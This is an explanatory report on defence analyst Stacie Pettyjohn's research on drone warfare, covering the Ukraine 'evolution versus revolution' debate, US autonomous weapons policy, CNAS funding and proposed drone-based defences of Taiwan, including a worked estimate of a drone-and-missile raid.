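# Stacie Pettyjohn on drones, autonomy and AI in modern warfare

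## Pettyjohn's career, her methods and the terms of the drone debate

Stacie Pettyjohn is an American political scientist who directs the Defense Program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. She works on defence strategy, military budgets, airpower and wargaming. Since 2024, much of her writing has been about drones, uncrewed aircraft that people fly remotely or that partly fly themselves. She argues that cheap drones have changed how battles are fought but have not yet revolutionized war, and that the United States and Taiwan are too slow in buying drones and defending against them. She bases this on the war in Ukraine, a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and drone attacks on US forces.

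The idea of a destructive drone goes back to World War I, according to CNAS's *How Low-Cost Drones Are Used in Modern Military Strikes* (2026), and current models range from palm-sized machines to aircraft that look like small planes. Many more armed groups can now afford accurate weapons. For decades the United States had a near monopoly on precision strike, the ability to hit a chosen target from far away. In *Countering the Swarm*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) argue that cheap drones have ended that monopoly. Militias that once fired inaccurate rockets and mortars now own Iranian drones that can hit a target hundreds of miles away and are cheap enough to buy in bulk. Pettyjohn and Campbell call this combination of accuracy and numbers "precise mass."

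### From RAND to CNAS

Pettyjohn earned her doctorate in foreign affairs at the University of Virginia and then spent over ten years at RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military. According to her biography on file with the U.S. House of Representatives, she co-directed RAND's Center for Gaming from 2014 to 2020 and directed the Strategy and Doctrine Program in Project Air Force, the part of RAND that works for the Air Force, from 2019 to 2021. Her publications from those years are mostly about military bases. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's profile, *Stacie L. Pettyjohn*, lists a history of the American military presence abroad since 1783, a study of the political problems host countries can cause, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of overseas bases. That background shows in her drone work, a good part of which concerns troops at fixed sites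 within an enemy's reach.

In 2020 Pettyjohn volunteered on the Biden administration's defence transition team. CNAS (2021) announced her appointment as head of its Defense Program on 30 March 2021. She still appears to hold the post. CNAS's *Why the US Is Losing the Drone War* (2026), from July, gives her that title, and in October 2026 the think tank published a report on nuclear strategy that she wrote with two colleagues. She also teaches a graduate course on wargaming at Johns Hopkins University.

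The first of her main drone reports, *Evolution Not Revolution* (February 2024), covers the war in Ukraine. *Swarms over the Strait* (June 2024) examines drones in a possible war over Taiwan, and *Countering the Swarm* (September 2025) examines the defence of US forces against drones. *Hellscape for Taiwan* covers the island's own defences.

She makes the same case to wider audiences. CNAS says her work has appeared in publications including *Foreign Affairs*, *War on the Rocks*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*. Broadcasters call on her when drones are in the news, as ABC News did during the unexplained sightings of December 2024 and Marketplace Tech did during the war with Iran in March 2026. She appeared before the House Armed Services Committee in July 2021, four months into her job at CNAS and well before her first big drone report.

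### How she works

*Countering the Swarm* is fairly typical of Pettyjohn's method. She and Campbell asked whether the Pentagon was buying enough of the right defences against drones, what lessons to draw from recent fighting in the Middle East, and whether US forces were ready for Chinese drones. They compared the strengths and weaknesses of each type of defence, reviewed the Pentagon's spending, wrote two case histories, and ran a tabletop exercise on how China might use drones in a war over Taiwan.

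Each kind of evidence has limits. The case histories rest largely on public sources such as news reports and official statements. In wartime this material tends to overstate success, because units publish video of drones hitting tanks and seldom of drones missing them. Pettyjohn also uses confidential interviews, which can correct for that bias, but readers can't check them. Budget data are more reliable, but they show only what the Pentagon has paid for and in what quantity, not whether the equipment works.

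Much of Pettyjohn's advice on Taiwan relies on tabletop exercises, which are structured games. The organizers write a scenario, divide experts into teams for the two sides, and tell each team what forces it has. The teams choose their moves and explain them, umpires or agreed rules determine the outcome, and the next turn starts from there. At RAND, Pettyjohn designed these games to try out new operational concepts, test how soldiers and machines might fight together, and examine how a war might turn nuclear.

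Such a game is good at bringing out options, because a clever opponent will think of moves that the planner did not. It also exposes shortages, as when a team fires its interceptors at cheap drones for three turns and has none left when the missiles arrive. And it catches bad assumptions, such as that a plan can rely on an airfield the other side would obviously hit first.

A wargame cannot give the probability of victory. Experts play the scenario once or a few times, and different people would have played it differently. More seriously, the organizers choose numbers such as how many drones get through and how well the jamming works, so the result can't be evidence for those numbers. Pettyjohn and Campbell warn that without much larger and better counter-drone defences the United States "could lose a war over Taiwan". A wargame can support the "could" by showing a believable route to defeat,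 but it can't show how likely that route is.

### Who pays for CNAS

CNAS takes money from individuals, companies, foundations and governments. It says it keeps sole editorial control of its work, makes this a written condition of every contribution, takes no institutional positions on policy, and names its donors once a year.

Defence firms are well represented among the center's supporters. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security* reproduces the list for fiscal year 2020. Northrop Grumman gave $500,000 or more. Lockheed Martin, Huntington Ingalls, Leidos and Leonardo DRS each gave between $100,000 and $249,999, while Raytheon, BAE Systems, L3Harris and Palantir were in the next band down. Two Pentagon offices gave at least $250,000 each. Taiwan's representative office in the United States gave at least $100,000 to the center, which publishes advice on Taiwan's defence.

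The Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of American military interventions, gives a more recent figure in *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026). It puts CNAS's income from Pentagon contractors in 2024 at $1.42 million, second only to the Atlantic Council among think tanks that disclose their donors. InfluenceWatch reports total revenue of about $14.1 million for that year, so contractors supplied roughly a tenth. CNAS also advertises a corporate programme that gives paying companies access to its experts. For $35,000, a company can request two private briefings a year, and for $125,000 it can request six and nominate an executive to the board of advisors.

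Critics can point to one episode that directly concerns drones. In 2016, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*, CNAS received $250,000 for a report on drone exports, and its chief executive at the time sent the proposal to the United Arab Emirates' ambassador and asked whether it was what he had in mind. CNAS then published a report suggesting that American reluctance to export drones was driving buyers, including the Emirates, to China.

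That was five years before Pettyjohn arrived, and neither the episode nor the totals show that a donor shaped anything she wrote. Interests do overlap, though. *Countering the Swarm* calls for more of a low-cost guided rocket, the Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System, which BAE Systems makes. The report also discloses that the data company Obviant supported its budget analysis. But a call for cheap weapons in large numbers is unlikely to please firms that earn most of their money from expensive aircraft and ships. It is probably sensible to check whether evidence from outside CNAS supports each recommendation.

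### The vocabulary of drone warfare

Military drones are designed for armed forces. One example is the American MQ-9 Reaper, which carries missiles and returns to base after a mission. Commercial drones, such as the small camera quadcopters made by the Chinese firm DJI, are sold to anyone. Soldiers use these quadcopters to scout nearby ground and sometimes to drop grenades.

A kamikaze drone, or one-way attack drone, destroys itself by crashing into its target. Iran's Shahed-136 is the best-known example. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is small and fast, and its pilot steers it using video from its camera, usually wearing goggles. A pilot who flies one into a tank's open hatch is also using it as a kamikaze drone. The categories overlap because they describe different things, such as who a drone was built for, how it attacks and how its pilot sees.

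The Pentagon calls drones "attritable" if they are cheap enough to lose in large numbers and replace. An army that loses a hundred FPV drones in a day orders more, but a hundred Reapers would be a serious loss for any air force.

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to checking that the attack worked. Pettyjohn and Campbell apply it to defence against drones, where the steps are to find the drone, fix its position, identify it, track it, defeat it and assess the result, usually within minutes. If one step fails, the whole chain fails. They think the first step is often the hardest because air defence radars are designed to detect large, fast jets, and small drones fly low and slowly. Ukraine's methods for finding drones include microphones on mobile-phone towers, which pick up the distinctive noise of a Shahed.

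Electronic warfare means jamming or deceiving radio links, satellite navigation and sensors. When a jammer drowns out the signal between an FPV drone and its pilot, the pilot's screen goes blank and the drone generally misses or crashes.

The titles of Pettyjohn's reports use two terms with specific meanings, "swarm" and "revolution". A swarm, in the strict sense, is a group of drones that coordinate their behaviour among themselves without a pilot for each one, so fifty drones flown by fifty pilots are not a swarm. Pettyjohn uses the term "stack" when human operators coordinate several kinds of drone. A revolution in military affairs is a change in technology, doctrine and organization so deep that it alters how wars are fought. The usual example is the German campaign of 1940. France also had good tanks, but Germany had built its armoured divisions around radios, close air support and a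 plan for using them together. The title *Evolution Not Revolution* applies this standard, under which a new weapon alone is not a revolution, even if it kills a great many people.

### Who chooses the target

Arguments about "AI drones" often run together three quite different arrangements.

In remote piloting, a person flies the drone by radio and camera until it hits, and the radio link is the weak point. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons under President Biden, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that Russian forces were constantly jamming Ukrainian FPV pilots. Some Ukrainian units switched to fibre-optic cable, which can be cut but not jammed.

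Terminal guidance deals with the same problem in software. The pilot flies the drone most of the way and picks the target, such as a particular truck. The drone then steers itself over the last stretch, even if it loses its link to the pilot. Horowitz calls this last-mile autonomy.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Horowitz's example is a munition that someone launches towards an area where it switches on its sensor and compares one image after another with what it has learned about Russian tanks. When it finds a match, it attacks, though the person who launched it never saw that tank.

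Terminal guidance and autonomous weapons are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. Horowitz mentions drones that carry a library of permitted targets and can keep going after the link fails. Such a drone is using terminal guidance if it continues towards the truck its pilot had already chosen, but it is an autonomous weapon if it may pick any vehicle in the library. The two could look identical to an observer.

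Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, sets American policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and rigorous testing of semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Senior officials must also review some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack.

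The last point surprises people, including some inside the Pentagon, and Horowitz (2025) wrote *Autonomous Weapon Systems* to correct the misunderstanding. He is defending his own office's text, but his main example is convincing. Since 1980 the US Navy has had the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships. An operator can switch it to automatic when there are too many incoming missiles for a person to track, and exercises human judgement in deciding to do so. Defensive weapons of this kind and non-lethal weapons are exempt from the extra reviews.

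In July 2026, Tan (2026) found in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there was still no shared understanding of what "autonomous weapons" means. Horowitz had the same complaint about the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", which the AI company Anthropic used in its dispute with the Pentagon. He would rather ask where a given weapon could work reliably. He thinks software that recognizes warships or bombers is comparatively easy to test because few things at sea or in the sky resemble them. An autonomous tank would meet far more varied situations, and a weapon that had to judge whether an individual person was a combatant would be harder still to justify.

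## Ukraine: why she calls drone warfare an evolution

In *Evolution Not Revolution*, Pettyjohn (2024) concludes that drones had not brought about a revolution in military affairs in Ukraine. CNAS published the report on 8 February 2024, but her account of the fighting runs only from the invasion in February 2022 to the late summer of 2023, when Ukraine's counteroffensive was making little progress. It therefore leaves out the period soon afterwards, when drones began to do much of the killing.

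She worked mostly from think tank studies, press reports, and the videos and photographs that both armies post online. She also confidentially interviewed American and NATO officials and specialists on the two armies. She did no fieldwork in Ukraine. Because the videos show almost only hits, she uses them only as evidence that soldiers tried a certain drone against a certain target, not to estimate success rates.

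### The argument of 2024

Pettyjohn takes her standard for a "revolution in military affairs" from the strategist Andrew Krepinevich. He reserves the term for changes that raise the fighting power of armed forces dramatically, "often an order of magnitude or greater". Such changes make older weapons, methods and organizations obsolete. She grants that drones meet the lower standard of an important military innovation.

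Her case starts with the people flying the drones. Nearly every drone had a pilot, and quadcopter pilots usually had a partner who matched the video to a map. Crews coordinated by hand, often over WhatsApp or Google Meet. Ukraine's Delta software gathered sightings from drones, satellites and informants on a shared map, but soldiers entered the data manually and uploaded drone footage daily, not live. Another program, Kropyva, matched guns to targets much faster, and gun crews using it could fire within 30 seconds of receiving coordinates. Even so, headquarters and front-line units often withheld information from each other, so information from a drone mainly helped the gunners its crew could reach.

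The drones were also small. Pettyjohn (2024) wrote in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* that a basic American 155mm artillery shell contains almost 24 pounds of explosive, while an FPV drone carries about three. A howitzer crew can also fire many shells in quick succession, whereas each FPV drone needs its own pilot. She concluded that even large numbers of small drones could not replace artillery.

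Drones helped the artillery find targets. A drone covers more ground than a scout on foot, sees over obstacles, and lets gunners correct their aim after the first shell. Russian units with their own drone could hit a newly discovered target within three to five minutes. Pettyjohn therefore considers reconnaissance much more important than drone strikes, despite the impression social media gives.

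Neither side kept an advantage for long. Between June and December 2022, four detectors in Ukraine built by the American company Edgesource picked up 2,624 individual Ukrainian DJI quadcopters and only 284 Russian ones. From October 2022 to March 2023, they picked up 3,901 Ukrainian and 3,817 Russian ones. Pettyjohn acknowledges that the detectors covered a small area and that the two periods overlap, but the trend fits what observers reported elsewhere. Russia also copied Ukraine's FPV attacks. The first recorded Ukrainian attack was in July 2022, and by June 2023 Russian troops were making them regularly.

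This copying explains why drones didn't decide the war, but it is weaker evidence that they hadn't revolutionized it. Both sides had machine guns in 1914, so neither gained a lasting edge from them, yet infantry could no longer attack as it had before. Her verdict rests on her other points: humans still piloted the drones, networks were patchy, warheads were small and artillery still dominated.

### Cheap losses and drone stacks

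Large drones did badly once air defences were working. Ukraine began the war with 24 Turkish TB2s, which carry guided bombs, and Russia shot most of them down in March 2022. Losses of small drones were also high. A Ukrainian quadcopter lasted three flights on average, and the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month.

Protecting each drone against jamming would have raised its price without guaranteeing its survival, so both armies bought cheap drones in larger numbers. Pettyjohn calls this "resiliency through reconstitution". Single drones are fragile, but the fleet recovers because factories and volunteers replace the losses, so commanders can order flights that will probably fail. Defenders also have to decide whether a drone is worth an interceptor. Ukrainian crews sometimes let Russian Orlan-10 reconnaissance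 drones pass because an interceptor was harder to replace than the drone.

Drones worked best in stacks, flying at different heights so they didn't collide. In a typical stack, a long-endurance drone watches from high up. When its crew sees something, another drone goes lower to confirm the target and fix its position, and then a gun or a kamikaze drone attacks. One of the drones stays to check the damage.

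Russia used a stack to hunt air defences. A jamming drone called the Leer-3 flew high to tempt a Ukrainian missile battery into firing. An Orlan-10 below it located the launcher from its signals, and another Orlan-10 marked the launcher and passed the target to the artillery. Human crews coordinated the drones, which is why Pettyjohn says the war had stacks and not swarms, though this stack might well have looked like a swarm to the battery. Stacks were hard to enlarge because more drones required more crews.

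The FPV drone was the newest drone in the stack. It cost $400 to $700 and was in effect an antitank weapon with a range of about six miles, roughly six times that of the most advanced conventional one. An army could buy between 500 and 900 FPV drones for the price of one American Javelin missile, which Pettyjohn gives as $368,778.

FPV drones were hard to fly, though, and only 60 to 70 percent of Ukraine's trainee pilots passed the month-long course. Pettyjohn writes in one place that the drones miss more often than not, and in another reports operators' claims that they hit half the time, so the true rate is uncertain. A hit by an expert or lucky pilot might destroy a tank, but "more often FPV attacks at best will disable large vehicles", leaving artillery or aircraft to finish them.

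Russia used some drones far beyond the front, launching more than 1,600 Shaheds at Ukraine between September 2022 and August 2023, alone or together with missiles. The drones used up interceptors, revealed gaps in the defences and distracted the defenders from the missiles. Pettyjohn describes long-range kamikaze drones as "cheap cruise missiles", an affordable way to do a kind of bombing that already existed.

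Pettyjohn wrote that drones might revolutionize war if they became more autonomous, if armies connected them more widely with other weapons, and if doctrine and organization changed as a result. She judged that Ukraine so far represented "at best, the early stages of a revolution". A month later she added that Ukraine's plan for a separate drone service "could be the harbinger of a revolution". She also worried that a separate service might cut drones off from the artillery they worked with.

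### How jamming pushed drones towards autonomy

Pettyjohn saw modest autonomy in early 2024. Many drones could take off, land and avoid collisions by themselves. Ukrainian developers were also working on terminal guidance for FPV drones. She called this "narrowly bounded autonomy" and pointed out that missiles such as the Javelin already had it.

She thought there were "few if any" fully autonomous drones in the war. The Ukrainian Saker Scout could supposedly recognize 64 kinds of target, and the journalist David Hambling reported that it had attacked without human control. Pettyjohn suspected that such drones were rare because they didn't work very well. Like Horowitz, she thinks software recognizes targets less reliably on land than at sea, and the task was even harder in Ukraine because both armies used camouflage and a mix of equipment. Manufacturers also exaggerate. Russia's Lancet,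 a kamikaze drone, was advertised as finding its own targets but fell short of the claims. That spring, The Cipher Brief quoted the analyst Zak Kallenborn as calling the Lancet's autonomy "generally not great".

Jamming gave both sides a strong reason to adapt. In Bakhmut in spring 2023, Ukrainian soldiers reported losing control of their quadcopters after only 500 metres. Russia could not jam everywhere, and its jammers also disabled its own drones, so it had to switch the jammers off when it attacked.

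One answer to jamming was to control drones through fibre-optic cables. In an early 2025 interview for The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A*, Pettyjohn noted that these drones also worked only at short range. One Ukrainian unit told her that it ordered drones no more than a week before a mission, because the enemy's jamming would probably have changed by the time drones ordered earlier were flown.

The other answer to jamming was terminal guidance, software that handles the last stretch of the flight. It could change more than fibre-optic drones, which still need a skilled pilot all the way to the target. Pettyjohn had predicted in 2024 that making this hardest part of the flight easier could ease the shortage of trained pilots. By February 2026, *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) was describing "software-defined" FPV drones that operate despite jamming.

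In the 2025 interview, she explained that swarms were also held back by cheap radios, which interfere with each other and limit how many drones can fly in one area. Better radios would solve the problem but cost more.

By November 2025 Ukraine was fielding drones with target recognition, strike coordination and what the KSE Institute (2025), part of the Kyiv School of Economics, calls "swarm intelligence". It names the Ukrainian firms Swarmer and The Fourth Law as examples. It is less clear how much of the fighting these drones do. In mid-2026 Can Kasapoğlu of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, described a battle "fought at machine speed and dictated by algorithms". About two months earlier, though, Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, judged that fully autonomous weapons were still immature and that most of the intelligence behind the drones was human.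 His caution is somewhat more credible because mature swarms would have helped his argument. Ukraine has software for coordinating groups of drones, but there is little sign that swarms have displaced stacks.

### The case for a revolution

An adviser who spent two years training Ukraine's forces rejected Pettyjohn's conclusion by name in *The Unmanned Systems Fight in Ukraine*, published on the website NCUO. The adviser notes that Pettyjohn's report circulated widely in the US Air Force, but the adviser states "unequivocally" that uncrewed systems are a revolution. The adviser has field experience that Pettyjohn lacked, but that experience can mainly show that fighting has changed, which Pettyjohn accepts, and not whether the change meets Krepinevich's standard.

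Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, makes a fuller case. He argues that Western armies have relied since the 1990s on small numbers of accurate, expensive weapons. Ukraine has made accurate weapons cheap enough to use in bulk. It reportedly produced and deployed 4 million drones in 2025. The Australian Army Research Centre puts the figure at 4.5 million FPV drones a year, compared with about 5,000 drones in 2022.

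Zagorodnyuk also thinks air superiority protects an army less than it used to. An air force may keep enemy jets away and still leave its troops exposed to thousands of small drones just above the ground. He therefore considers Pettyjohn's objection that drones never won air superiority irrelevant. Troops who gather in large groups come under attack before they reach the enemy, so Russia has largely turned to assault teams of a few soldiers.

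His most striking figure is that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's force and cause over 80 percent of enemy casualties. Taken at face value, each of their members accounts for about sixteen times as many casualties as a soldier elsewhere in the force, which would exceed Krepinevich's order of magnitude. There is good reason to be cautious about that ratio, because drone crews need infantry to hold the line and mines to stop vehicles, and each casualty is credited to whoever struck last. Krepinevich's standard also concerns the power of whole armed forces. A proper test would compare an army with drones to a similar army without them, and this war doesn't offer that comparison.

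The timing supports Zagorodnyuk. NCUO's *Ukraine Lessons for SOF in Large Scale Combat Operations*, written for special operations forces, reports that artillery caused the most casualties until early 2024, when drones overtook it by a wide margin. Ukrainian soldiers cited in Fine Day Radio's *Ukraine War Transformed as Small Drones Replace Tank Battles After Four Years* put the drone share at under 10 percent in 2022 and 80 percent in 2025. These estimates come from one side in the war, but both show drones becoming the main cause of casualties. Pettyjohn was probably right about artillery in the period she studied, but her description began to go out of date around the month she published it.

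Her claim that the effects stay local has also been challenged. In early 2025 she put the reach of small drones at "10, maybe 15, 20 kilometers at most". The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, describes Russian drones threatening a supply highway at least 25 kilometres behind the front, which led Ukraine to temporarily close stretches of it to civilians. Zagorodnyuk points to Ukrainian drones that strike depots and command posts 30 to 300 kilometres away. He also rejects the comparison with cheap cruise missiles. Russian operators could steer and redirect some long-range drones in flight until Ukraine restricted their use of Starlink satellite links in February 2026.

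### The sceptics' reply

Pettyjohn is less sceptical than some others in this debate, because she thinks drones have transformed the battlefield. Her report cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who argued in August 2023 that new technology had not revolutionized the war. In her summary, the sceptics argue that drones do the jobs of older weapons without a person aboard, that they are vulnerable to jamming and air defences, and that troops can still protect themselves by spreading out and hiding.

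Spreading out keeps soldiers alive, but a scattered force struggles to break through a defended line. The small Russian assault parties support Biddle's point that armies adapt, and they also show how much drones now determine the form of an attack.

A stronger objection is that the circumstances of this war favour drones. The airpower analyst Justin Bronk argues in Foreign Affairs that cheap drones have done so well because neither side controls the air and neither has managed large-scale manoeuvre since mid-2023. Both lost many of their best armoured units early in the war. An essay in War on the Rocks, whose authors say they are revising some of their earlier views, cites as a parallel the historian Jeremy Black's remark that "the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry". Drones may likewise owe part of their success to the weaknesses of the armies fighting this war.

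Zagorodnyuk accepts that shortages pushed Ukraine towards drones, but he denies that they are merely "poor man's airpower". He cites Iran's use of Shaheds against American forces and their allies, who had far better air forces. That is decent evidence that cheap long-range drones trouble a rich opponent. It is less relevant to FPV drones on a front where one side's bombers can fly freely, which is the case Bronk has in mind.

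The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, observes that tanks and aircraft also changed repeatedly during the Second World War, although almost none of the weapons were new inventions. On this view, rapid change is normal in wartime, so the speed of drone development doesn't by itself prove a revolution.

### What the two sides actually dispute

Much of the disagreement is over what "revolution" means. Pettyjohn, following Krepinevich, expects a revolution to make old weapons and organizations obsolete. Zagorodnyuk expects it to make established doctrines unreliable, and he says that earlier revolutions left many older weapons in use. Ukraine's continuing need for artillery is therefore evidence against a revolution by her definition but hardly matters by his. Hoffman, Ekici and Ruth also distinguish a revolution in military affairs from a still broader "military revolution".

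Pettyjohn and Zagorodnyuk disagree less than their titles suggest. Pettyjohn saw "at best, the early stages of a revolution", while Zagorodnyuk describes a transformation "still in its early stages" and says it remains to be seen whether everyone will call it a revolution. Pettyjohn wrote in March 2024 that the question was in many ways "an academic debate", irrelevant to the larger point that drones were profoundly changing how soldiers fight.

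Other disagreements would remain even if everyone adopted the same definition. Bronk and Zagorodnyuk disagree about what would happen if an army with many drones fought one with a strong air force. Observers also disagree about how much the new software contributes in combat. More evidence could settle these questions, and the first matters a great deal to anyone who wants to apply Ukraine's experience elsewhere.

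### Did her thesis move, or did the war?

Pettyjohn has described drones more favorably since 2024. In the early 2025 interview, The Cipher Brief quotes her as saying that small drones had "profoundly transformed close combat", though she still called them "more of a complement than a replacement" for other weapons. Her view of drone boats shifted more clearly. In her 2024 report, she called them a "niche part" of the war effort, but a year later she said their Black Sea campaign was "probably" one of the biggest successes for drones.

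The contrast is sharpest for tanks. In 2024 FPV drones usually disabled large vehicles at best, but in February 2026 Pettyjohn and Campbell wrote that FPV drones "destroy even heavily armored tanks". Both statements can be true, because the first is about the usual result of an attack and the second only about what is possible. Pettyjohn had already described such a kill in March 2024, with one drone immobilizing the tank and others then hitting the fuel tank or the rear of the turret.

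The newer sentence still doesn't say how many drones it takes. The old qualification would have been useful to a buyer, since the paper urges Taiwan to acquire drones in large numbers. FPV drones also don't do all the damage. A ChinaTalk discussion with the analysts Rob Lee and Shashank Joshi attributes many vehicle losses to a combination of FPV drones, larger bombers that fly at night, and mines laid by drones. One Ukrainian bomber group claims, based on its own data, to have damaged or destroyed 2,000 tanks.

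Tank crews have changed their behaviour. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), the Ukrainian platoon commander Valentyn Bohdanov says of armoured vehicles, "They won't enter an open field". His own tank stays hidden under netting. By keeping tanks out of the open, drones achieve much of what an antitank weapon is meant to do, whether or not they destroy the tanks.

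The war seems to have changed more than her thesis has. Of the conditions she set in 2024, Ukraine has made the most progress on organization, and less on autonomy than on networks. It appointed a commander for its new Unmanned Systems Forces in June 2024, according to the Long War Journal's *Ukraine's new Unmanned Systems Forces takes shape* (2024). Zagorodnyuk says its improved networks can cut the time between finding and attacking a target to minutes or even seconds.

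Later events weakened one of her arguments. A small drone still carries far less explosive than a shell, but millions of accurate drones turned out to kill more soldiers than artillery did. Calling drone warfare an "evolution" was defensible for the fighting up to the late summer of 2023. By her own conditions, the case for "revolution" is considerably stronger in 2026, although the widespread autonomy she expected to cause one has still not arrived.

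## Taiwan: cheap drones, jamming and weapons that choose their own targets

American drone crews trying to stop an invasion of Taiwan would start much farther from their targets than Ukrainian crews, who usually work within a few kilometres of the troops they are attacking. In CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), Pettyjohn, Hannah Dennis and Molly Campbell examined which lessons of recent drone wars would apply to that fight. They concluded that China was better placed to use drones than either Taiwan or the United States.

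They first compiled a dataset of military drones that countries had sought or received between January 1995 and September 2023. Israel and the United States had long dominated this market and used their position to control who got the drones. According to CNAS (2024), the drones spread much faster once Iran, China and Turkey began selling them.

The authors then compared the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, and Ukraine up to September 2023. In Libya, Turkish TB2 drones and air defences helped the government in Tripoli repel an offensive supported by Chinese-made drones. In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy Armenian air defences and attack forces far behind the front. The comparison supported Pettyjohn's finding from Ukraine that drones matter most as spotters for artillery. Apart from Ukraine's drone boats in the Black Sea, though, these wars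 offer little evidence about attacking a fleet.

The authors ran a tabletop exercise on the invasion itself to develop new ways of using drones. Their conclusion about China's advantage depends less on the exercise than on geography and what each side owns. That is probably a strength, since such games are limited in what they can prove.

### Why distance hurts the United States

The Taiwan Strait is 170 kilometres wide, and the big American bases on Okinawa are roughly 600 kilometres from Taipei. An FPV drone can't cover a tenth of the distance from Okinawa. Drones that can make the trip need bigger airframes and more fuel, so they cost more and the Pentagon can afford fewer of them. Flying or shipping small drones to the island after the war starts would tie up scarce transport and expose it to Chinese fire.

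China can launch drones from its own coast, and it has a large and varied fleet of fairly cheap ones. In Keller's *The Pentagon Is Planning a Drone ‘Hellscape’ to Defend Taiwan* (2024), Pettyjohn called the small drones that China could launch from the mainland "potentially more concerning" than its copies of large American models. China's lead is in numbers and proximity more than in software. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), from CNA, a research organization unrelated to CNAS, finds that China has largely lagged behind the leading military powers in research on autonomous swarms.

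Pettyjohn and her co-authors told the Pentagon to buy "good enough" drones, with enough range to be useful in the Pacific and cheap enough to lose in large numbers. Large American drones such as the MQ-9 have the range, but as FlightGlobal noted, the team expected them to fare badly in contested airspace, and the United States has relatively few. The team also wanted autonomous kamikaze drones to overwhelm Chinese ships' air defences.

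The authors also advised Washington to consider storing short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan before any war. That would largely solve the distance problem, but China claims the island and might treat an American arsenal there as a provocation. They said Washington should weigh the military benefit against the "geostrategic risk".

### Making the hellscape Taiwan's job

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said in June 2024 that he would turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. The drones would give other forces time to get into place. In February 2026, Pettyjohn and Campbell borrowed the word "hellscape" for a plan that Taiwan would carry out itself.

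In the Irregular Warfare Podcast's *Hellscape Taiwan* (2026), Pettyjohn explained the change. Small drones like those Ukraine uses suit defenders who are already on the island. The Trump administration was also pressing allies to do more for their own defence.

Under the plan, Taiwan's soldiers would hide, keep moving and wait for the Chinese fleet to sail. They would make little effort to stop the opening bombardment, because Chinese missiles would soon overwhelm Taiwan's defences. By one estimate, the Chinese navy can land 19,000 troops in a single trip, whereas the Allies landed about 156,000 in Normandy on the first day. China's ships would have to cross many times, so disabling a ship early would keep it out of all the later crossings.

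Pettyjohn and Campbell arrange the defence in four layers, adapting a 2009 RAND study that relied on missiles and mines. In the outer layer, from 80 to 40 kilometres off the coast, Taiwan would attack the fleet with cruise missiles, kamikaze drones, drone boats and underwater drones. The aerial drones would carry 50 to 100 kilograms of explosive, which is unlikely to sink a ship, but a hit on its radar or communications could leave it unable to carry out its mission. A drone boat carrying 180 kilograms might sink even a large warship by striking it at the waterline.

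Between 40 and 5 kilometres, the big amphibious ships would stop and send the troops on in landing craft, which have little defence against air attack. Drones would lay mines in their path and replace the ones that Chinese crews cleared. As the landing craft moved slowly through the mines, salvos of 15 to 20 drones would attack them from several directions. Taiwan can't yet do all of this. Its Wanxiang mines weigh at least 600 kilograms, too much for most drones, so the authors want a new mine of 50 to 100 kilograms.

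A landing craft doing 15 knots takes about 11 minutes to cover the last 5 kilometres to the beach, and a fast hovercraft takes less than three. At that range the defenders can see their targets and would use FPV drones, guided rockets and short-range missiles. Landing craft then have to sit still on the beach while they unload, which RAND assumes takes about an hour. Mines would block the beach exits while drones attacked the infantry and antitank missiles hit the vehicles.

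All of this depends on air defences that Taiwan mostly lacks. Launch crews need periods when Chinese aircraft stay away, but the authors expect China to destroy Taiwan's long-range missile batteries quickly. Three shorter-range NASAMS systems are due in February 2031, after the 2029 invasion imagined in *Hellscape Taiwan*, a March 2026 article by Pettyjohn and Campbell.

### One raid, worked through

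The report estimates that a single raid by 100 kamikaze drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles could damage about 10 ships. An endnote shows the calculation. Each weapon has to function, get through the defences and hit, strike a ship that no other weapon has already hit, and do enough damage to disable it. Pettyjohn and Campbell assign a probability to each step, in that order:

- Drones: 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.5 ships
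- Harpoons: 50 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 7.9 ships

The missiles make up a third of the weapons but do three quarters of the damage. On these figures, disabling one ship takes 40 drones but only six or seven Harpoons.

The authors estimated these probabilities, and they gave a slow propeller drone the same one-in-two chance as a cruise missile of getting through and hitting, which looks high. If the drone's chance were one in four, 100 drones would disable just over one ship.

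The calculation also leaves out the main reason for firing both weapons together. Pettyjohn and Campbell argue that drones and decoys force ships to use up their interceptors, which should help the missiles get through. But the formula gives the Harpoons a 0.5 chance of hitting whether or not drones fly with them. If Pettyjohn and Campbell are right about interceptors, a mixed raid should do somewhat better than their figure.

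China's navy has more than 140 major surface combatants, its larger fighting ships. If every raid did as well as the first, disabling all of them would take 14 raids, with 1,400 drones and 700 Harpoons. The State Department has cleared the sale of 464 Harpoons to Taiwan, enough for nine raids. Taiwan also makes its own Hsiung Feng missiles and, according to reports from 2025, is spending $536 million on 232 more of them. Later raids might disable more ships if the ships ran out of interceptors, or fewer if Chinese aircraft found the launchers.

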